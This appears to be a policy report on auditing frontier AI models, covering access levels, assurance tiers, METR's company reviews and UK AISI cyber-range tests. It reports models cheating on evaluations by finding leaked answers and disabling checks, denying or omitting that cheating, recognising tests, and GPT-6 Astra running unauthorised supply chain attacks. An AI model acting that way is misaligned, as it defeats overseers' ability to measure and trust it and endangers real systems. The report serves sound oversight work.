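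Evaluators often call access through questions and answers "black-box" and full access to a model's internals "white-box". "Grey-box" access lies between the two, but the term has no settled meaning. Charnock and colleagues use it for access to output probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to server logs, system prompts and records of the tools a model used, but none of the model's internals. An agreement that promises grey-box access is therefore ambiguous, and an agency would do better to list each item it wants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, aims to build shared approaches to evaluation and could usefully start by agreeing on these terms.

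The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that is. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, though the AI Office may read the code differently. They recommend black-box access and a little information for a minor update to an existing model, and grey-box access and substantial information for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. They would reserve white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for very large jumps in capability and for cases where the decision to release depends on the result of the evaluation.

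### Information beyond the model

Brundage and colleagues list 37 types of access that a company could give an auditor. Only seven are ways of using or examining the model and the system around it. The others include test results, server logs, board minutes, emails about approvals, complaints from users and casual conversations with employees.

An auditor first needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, and with which settings. Developers often change a model's filters, the tools it can use and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) without changing the product's name. A model that could only write text last month may be able to run programs this month, so an auditor's earlier findings may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when any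 of those assumptions stops being true.

Logs of a developer's own tests let the auditor check the developer's figures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses the part of an Anthropic risk report in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey summary had counted one missing response as negative, and it criticised the survey's small sample and framing. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but it judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR.

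A yes-or-no statement is much weaker evidence than a log. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement gives an auditor some reassurance, but it doesn't show how many internal tests the company ran or how thorough they were.

The auditor also needs to know how the developer trained the model, because training affects how far the model's visible reasoning can be trusted. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, and sent the company a checklist of ten assumptions. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's reasoning would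 look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, which METR would have struggled to discover by testing the model.

Compute records, which show how a company used its chips, can reveal work that the company didn't disclose. Suppose a company's chips could deliver 100 units of computing in a quarter, and its declared training runs and services account for 70. The auditor can ask what happened to the other 30. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have trained a model that no auditor has examined. Estimates that the company calculates itself are less useful. Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute"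 (a measure that adjusts for improvements in algorithms) it had used for newer models, but METR could not directly verify them.

A company's statement that it found no concerning incidents means little unless the company looked for them carefully. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

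Internal risk assessments show which dangers a company considered, and decision records show what it did about them. If a developer's policy requires a biology test before each release, but the test record is dated two days after the release, either staff skipped the test or someone filled in the form late. Interviews can help the auditor find out which. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the company's answers to the checklist, which gave them a chance to object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. That is some reassurance, though one person can know only a small part of what a company does.

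### What the auditor needs from the agency

An auditor who knows AI models well may not know which attacks worry the government. If criminals are exploiting one type of hospital software, a test on another type could produce a reassuring but irrelevant result. Even if the intelligence about the criminals is secret, the government can give the auditor enough to build a test by describing the software, the attackers' skills and the time they would have.

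The agency also has to decide how much harm is too much. An auditor might report that novices completed 40% of the steps in a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 25% without it. Officials should set the threshold themselves, because whether that difference justifies asking for a delay is a political judgement. The auditor should keep some freedom over how to measure the harm. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of just checking the company's. It seems sensible to apply this to agencies too, since officials can also prefer a particular result.

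The auditor needs to know what decision the agency will base on the result, because that determines which mistakes would be worse. If the agency is deciding whether to ask for a delay, missing a dangerous ability could be disastrous, so the auditor should spend its time testing a version of the model with reduced safeguards and trying hard to draw out its abilities. If the agency is deciding whether to warn hospitals about a model already on sale, the agency needs to know what the public version does, because a warning based on a version nobody can buy might waste the hospitals' time.

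### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who has spent three weeks with an API and one who has spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence each audit's conclusions deserve. At each higher level, the auditor has to take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
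|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about its training, its other systems and its everyday practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; some model internals, samples of logs and training data, compute records, and interviews in several departments | That the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
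| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; all models including their weights, all relevant staff, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips themselves | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

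Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are meant mainly to catch mistakes, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 should also catch deception. After three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above a certain size. AAL-4 is intended for cases in which the audited party may use every opportunity to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

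"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it. It matches the best current practice, and even a short outside audit provides evidence that a company's self-assessment cannot. The paper calls for audits to reach AAL-2 soon at the leading companies, where undetected errors could do the most harm. These might be, for example, companies that released a system in the past year that was no more than three months behind the best one available. At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. The paper predicted that this would become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

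The higher levels depend on tools that do not yet work well enough. To rule out a hidden training run, for example, AAL-3 auditors would need computing records that cover all of the company's chips and that the company could not alter unnoticed. AAL-4 auditors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips, which could mean taking some apart. The paper calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" today and AAL-4 infeasible. It estimates that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments begin soon. An agency planning an audit now should therefore treat AAL-2 as the realistic upper limit and be suspicious of a contractor who promises to rule out deliberate deception.

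### A biological safeguard claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its filters block at least 99% of requests for help making a dangerous pathogen, in every product that uses the model.

At AAL-1, the auditors have three weeks of API access to the model. Their biologists write 1,000 dangerous requests, and 8 get past the filters. The auditors then switch the filters off and find that the model gives useful answers to 600 of the requests, which shows that the filters are needed. The developer also gives them an overview of its safeguards and a signed statement that the filters run in all products.

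The auditors can report that the filters blocked 99.2% of their requests in one product. They should add that the true rate could be as low as about 98.4%, because 8 failures are too few for a precise estimate. The result is consistent with the developer's claim but does not prove it. The auditors have also learned little about whether the filters would stop an attacker who spends weeks rephrasing the same request, and they have only the developer's statement that the claim holds in every product.

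At AAL-2, the auditors have months and can check those words directly. They obtain a list of products, samples of the filters' logs and past incident reports, and they interview the engineers who maintain the filters. They also repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that the version they examined is the one on sale. Suppose the logs show that one product, used by a few large customers, has bypassed the filters since a software update in the spring. The developer's claim is then false, even if the filters work as well as the developer said wherever they are switched on.

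Safeguards can fail unnoticed for a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month classifier gap, which affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those months, Anthropic could in good faith have given an auditor a signed statement that the classifiers were working. An AAL-2 audit would have been more likely to find the gap, but only if the auditors had sampled the affected part of the system.

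### METR's trial at four developers

METR has tested how deep access might work across several companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

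Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR combined this with published material and its own tests. It ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, including one to hack METR's infrastructure, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The companies privately reported some incidents in which their models had misbehaved. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

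METR considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Testing a model can help answer all three questions, but METR could not judge the safeguards without knowing which permissions the agents had and who was monitoring them.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but METR did not need their approval to publish. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. This was a clear improvement on some earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit its reports to the company for approval.

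Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR said it would disclose these changes publicly only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also let companies withdraw unannounced before they approved the release of their information, so readers of the report cannot tell whether another company took part and then left. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its decisions.

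METR also had to trust the companies' descriptions of their monitoring and their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR could test how the models behaved, but such tests cannot confirm how the companies trained them. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR examined whole companies and had a lot of internal information, but the assessment covered only a month and depended partly on the companies' own accounts. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers broader access, close to that of its employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

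### Cost, secrecy and delay

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, accepts that outside assessment can build confidence in developers' safety claims and add expertise, but recommends it only "where appropriate". Giving auditors deep access is expensive, exposes trade secrets and can delay a release, so developers can reasonably ask whether the benefits justify it.

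Brundage and colleagues estimate that even an AAL-1 audit would cost at least $300,000, well above what the EU's tender could spend on each major model. For a large developer, the money probably matters less than the staff time needed to set up secure access, find documents and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate everything each time. A small developer would find the expense harder to bear, which is a good reason to ask for AAL-2 only from the leading companies.

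The objection about secrecy is more serious because evaluators who can fine-tune a model or inspect its filters learn how to defeat its safeguards, and an attacker who stole their notes would learn it too. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rules that limit each person to the information they need. These measures lower the risk but do not remove it, and auditors are targets themselves. METR's *Updates* report two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

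Secrecy can also make an audit hard to check. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had shared test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish's argument is a fair reason to keep details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an agency, whose officials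 can read the full report in confidence.

Developers also worry about delay. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and a month is a long time to hold back a product when competitors are about to release theirs. The developer may also change the model so much during that month that the evaluators test a version it never releases. With three weeks or less, however, evaluators can look for obvious weaknesses but usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

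Developers can avoid some of the delay by giving evaluators checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Evaluators could then prepare and try out their tests early, and use the last days before release to see whether the final version gives similar results. Auditors can also examine a company's security, decision procedures and incident records at any time. For the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, METR considers regular assessments of whole companies more promising than assessments of single models at release. An agency that already had such an assessment could use the weeks before a release to test the new model.

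## How a security evaluation is run and what its result can show

Once an agency has a model and the information it asked for, someone has to turn the agency's question into a test and work out what the score means. UK AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is a useful example because the institute published much of its method and later ran the same test on newer models. The model had to take over a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", in a 32-step attack. UK AISI was both the agency and the tester, but an agency that hires an outside auditor has to settle with the auditor, and on some points with the developer, who will make each decision.

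### The threat model and the tasks

The agency should settle the threat model. For example, the exercise The Last Ones represents an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network. The AI model starts by exploring the network and finishes when it controls all of it. UK AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Because the exercise starts inside the network, ministers cannot use it to judge how easily a model breaks in from outside.

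The auditor usually chooses the tasks that represent the steps of the attack. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Such tasks are cheap, and a computer can score them, but each tests a single skill. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they are also simpler than real attacks and poorly represent defenders' monitoring.

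For these reasons the institute began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the institute credits the American security firm with designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. This is a good use of a contractor, because the firm knows what company networks look like to an attacker and the institute can still decide which attack to simulate.

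A task can easily fail to test what the agency cares about. UK AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, was meant to cover attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but only because it got stuck in the part of the network used for ordinary office computing. The institute noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official worried about power stations could have found the failure reassuring, even though the test had barely measured the model's ability to attack such systems.

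### The model version and the rules

The developer decides which version of the model to supply, within the terms it has agreed with the agency. The auditor should record the exact version and settings, and check that they stay the same until the last run. After its April report, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, UK AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. An official who quoted the April figure in May would have been describing the earlier checkpoint, although both were called Mythos Preview.

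The auditor also writes the model's instructions, including which systems it may attack. In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. The instructions identified the simulated networks as in scope and named several systems as off limits. The institute also gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the institute did not tell them explicitly how they could use that access, and it considers this a possible reason why some of them acted against real targets. Vague rules also spoil the measurement, because a model's action is poor evidence that it disobeys if nobody told it the action was forbidden.

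### Elicitation

For elicitation, the auditor first builds a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The auditor should ask the developer which prompts and tools suit the model, since the developer usually knows. The auditor should also try other prompts and tools of its own, because a developer about to release a model has little reason to seek a higher score on a dangerous skill.

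Evaluators measure the budget in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with a larger budget. Its three completions therefore show what it could do with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a well-funded attacker could buy more.

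A low token limit can still be useful for comparing models over time. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks for this reason, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate a trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. An agency that wants to know how dangerous a model could become should ask for results without the limit. UK AISI has since reported that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

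An auditor cannot prove that it has found the best set-up, but it can raise the budget until the score stops rising, and it can compare several scaffolds on practice tasks before it starts the real ones. If it adjusted the scaffold on the real tasks, it might build in the answers. These checks take time that auditors often lack. On a harder network than The Last Ones, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically took more than 42 hours to succeed. If an auditor had four business days and found a fault in its scaffold after one such run, it would have time for about one more.

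### Repeated runs and what ten of them can show

A model's output depends partly on chance, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The auditor therefore repeats the task, and should fix the scoring rule before the first run so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and reported that the model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. For a model that never finishes, counting steps is more informative than counting completed attacks. But the steps are not equally hard, so a gain of two steps could be trivial or could mean that the model has got past the main obstacle.

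With only ten runs, luck has a large effect. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate in about 95% of cases. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of n runs, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. In the April test, p was 0.3 and n was 10, so z²/2n is 0.192 and z²/n is 0.384. The square root is 0.175, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.343. The interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10 gives about 31% to 83%.

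These intervals overlap a great deal, and ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show firmly that one is better. If both were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. UK AISI would need roughly 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. The newer checkpoint is still probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

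A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model's success rate is low. If a model fails all n runs, the upper 95% limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of failing every time. For ten runs the limit is about 26%, and the auditor would need 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5%. Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts on average has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

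The table gives the intervals for the main results UK AISI has published since April 2026. Zero Energy is a harder range that UK AISI used for a report in December.

| Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
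| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models solved the range, though one further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.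 A dozen runs are enough to show a difference this large between the models.

Auditors could often afford more runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 42 runs would cost about $7,000 in tokens, so before a release an auditor is more likely to run short of time than money. UK AISI has published a tool that helps save time by stopping tasks early once their results are no longer uncertain.

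All these intervals measure only the chance variation between runs on one network. They don't reflect how much that network differs from a real company's, and more runs on the same network would not change that. UK AISI partly allows for this problem when it calculates its trend from the narrow tasks, by varying the selection of tasks as well as the runs.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a run, with the model's commands, their results and as much of the model's reasoning as the developer lets the auditor see. The auditor reads transcripts to check whether a score is misleading. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI described a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in the models' tools. If a broken tool stops the model from opening a file, an automatic scorer records a failure that has nothing to do with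 the model's ability.

Models also cheat on evaluations. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman define this as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how its designers built it. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which a model gets information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. In CAISI's records, some models searched the internet for published solutions to hacking challenges, and others switched off a check in a program they were supposed to repair.

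The rate of successful cheating varies a lot between tests. It accounted for at least 0.3% of the records on Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, but for 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In that benchmark, a model has to exploit a specific known flaw and prove it by causing a certain effect on a server, but several models found other ways to cause the effect. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI itself had once left an answer in a configuration file, where the models found it.

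All five of the later models tested in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, also tried to cheat on cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often, but the institute warned that they may find methods that are harder to detect.

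Evaluators need to read the transcript to find out whether a model cheated. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often did not mention it either. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains how CAISI searches transcripts when there are too many for people to read. It uses other AI models to look for known kinds of cheating, and gives them examples of what to count and what to ignore. People then check the cases of successful cheating. UK AISI similarly combines an automated monitor with manual review. To the best of its knowledge, none of its published results came from cheating, but its records would not include cheating that nobody noticed.

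The auditor has to decide how to count runs in which the model succeeded through an unintended shortcut. Suppose a model takes over a network in 6 of 10 runs, but in 2 of those 6 it used an answer that someone had left on the system by mistake. The auditor could count those two as failures and report 4 of 10, or exclude them and report 4 of 8. Both are defensible, since nobody knows whether the model would have succeeded without the answer. The auditor should choose the rule in advance and state it in the report, because otherwise it could pick whichever figure suits its client.

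### Human and earlier-model baselines

Interpreting a score requires a comparison, such as how long the task takes a person. UK AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, and the institute did not report timing anyone on the exercise. It has timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Only a few people have attempted the six longest tasks, so a different group might have been faster or slower. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

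Comparisons with earlier models avoid these problems if the auditor tests all the models the same way. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Each had ten runs and the same token limit. Some older models had only five runs at that limit, and the institute stopped the oldest at 10 million tokens, so their scores are harder to compare.

Scores from different reports are easy to compare wrongly. In April, UK AISI gave Mythos Preview a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% soon afterwards, but UK AISI published that score alongside a figure of only 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch. The institute had probably changed the tasks or the set-up in between. An official who compared figures from the two reports would have reversed the order in UK AISI's own comparison, although the gap is small enough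 to be due to chance in either case.

The agency should choose the baseline, because the right one depends on the decision ministers face. If they want to know whether a new model makes attacks easier than they already are, the auditor should compare it with the best model attackers can use now, including any with published weights. If they want to know how much the model helps a criminal of average skill, which UK AISI's range tests did not measure, the auditor has to run an uplift study with human participants.

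### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Poor elicitation, a small budget and too few runs can hide a dangerous ability. The auditor can reduce these problems by spending more time and money. A model that detects that it is being tested is harder to deal with.

A model that detects that it is being tested may hold back an ability or follow rules it would otherwise ignore. It may also take more risks if it concludes that the targets are not real. Hiding a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside its test environment and tried to conceal where it was running. UK AISI reported that the agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. Auditors can look for signs of recognition in a model's reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing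 that down. They can also vary how realistic the environment looks, and if the score changes, they should not trust either result.

Cheating usually inflates a score, but it can also lower one. A model that uses up its budget attacking the scoring software may fail a task it could have solved, and an auditor who discards successful cheats lowers the score further. Some of what evaluators call cheating would also cause real harm outside the test. On CVE-Bench, models sometimes knocked a server offline by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the intended flaw. That doesn't solve the task as set, but an extortionist could use the same attack. Auditors should therefore report such runs separately instead of deleting them.

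An agency can put more trust in a low score if causes other than a lack of ability are unlikely. For example, the auditor might have had weeks to test the model, tried several scaffolds and found that more tokens made no difference. The transcripts might also show the model making the same basic mistake each time. Together, these findings would be reasonable evidence that this version lacks the ability, though better tools could change that within months.

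### Why a high score is not an estimate of risk

The Last Ones, a simulated network, had no active defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. UK AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

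Zero Energy partly answered that question. It had automated protection on its computers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, helped to review its design. But nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and the institute had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

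The security firm Irregular tested evasion separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in all of the firm's short network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the two models were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. A model can evidently become much better at breaking into systems without becoming better at avoiding detection, so a test range without defenders may exaggerate how much more dangerous the model has become. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict UK AISI's result on a network it called hardened. The two organizations probably define "hardened" differently, so an agency comparing their reports would have to check which protections each target had.

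UK AISI ran its range tests of the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. A real attacker has to get hold of the model, get past its safeguards, break into a network and avoid the defenders. Suppose a model takes over a network in 60% of test runs. If an attacker gets past the safeguards one time in ten, into the network one time in five and past the defenders half the time, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6%. That is a hundredth of the test score, but it still means about six successes in 1,000 attempts, and automation makes 1,000 attempts affordable. If the attacker found a way past the safeguards that worked every time, the chance of success on each later attempt would rise to 6%.

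Other differences mean that the real danger could be greater than the score suggests. UK AISI believes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could each have improved the results on Zero Energy. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A high score is therefore good evidence that an ability exists. To estimate how much harm will follow, the agency also needs information about attackers, safeguards and defences.

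### A test of behaviour: GPT-6 Astra

The range tests measure what a model can do when evaluators tell it to attack. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack without permission. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

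UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, and switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model had no internet access and that the evaluators gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

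These conditions affect the 29.2% figure, so it is not the rate at which Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. A model that has read about a string of failures may be more likely to go outside the rules, and a clear "no" to its requests might have stopped some of the attacks. Vague instructions do not fully explain the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

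The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% Wilson intervals would then be about 18–43% and 2–17%, which do not overlap.

UK AISI considers the main limitation to be that the models may have noticed that the environment was simulated. If Astra thought that nothing was real, it may have done things that it would avoid elsewhere. The institute concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, and the evidence supports this cautious conclusion.

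OpenAI was more favourable, reporting that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It cited a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. Both findings could be true, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming but worse when it faces a difficult hacking task and has run out of permitted options. OpenAI's test would be more useful to an agency deciding whether companies can use Astra for coding, and UK AISI's to one deciding how securely to contain it during a cyber evaluation.

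UK AISI based its test on earlier incidents and acknowledged that this method can miss kinds of misbehaviour that no previous model has shown. A good result on such a test would therefore be weaker evidence than the bad result UK AISI got.

### What the report must contain

The auditor should write the technical conclusion, and the agency should decide what to do about it. The developer can check the draft for factual errors and ask the auditor to protect secrets, but it should not choose the wording of the findings. The most common fault at this stage is a conclusion broader than the test. An auditor who only knows that a model failed ten times on one network should not conclude that the model "cannot carry out cyberattacks."

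The joint American and British report on OpenAI's o1, which US AISI (2024), now CAISI, published, is a reasonable model. It has separate sections on the design of the agent, the number and cost of attempts, statistical uncertainty and the review of transcripts. An agency that wants to rely on a report today should insist on these items:

- **Question and threat model.** The auditor states which attacker and target the test represents, and which steps of the attack it leaves out.
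- **Model.** The report identifies the exact version, the dates of the test, the settings and which safeguards were on.
- **Elicitation.** It describes the scaffold, tools, internet access and token limit, and states whether the score was still rising at that limit.
- **Tasks and rules.** It explains what the tasks measure, whether the model could have seen them before, what the instructions allowed and how the auditor defined success.
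- **Results.** It gives the number of runs and successes with an interval, and accounts for every run that broke off or that the auditor excluded.
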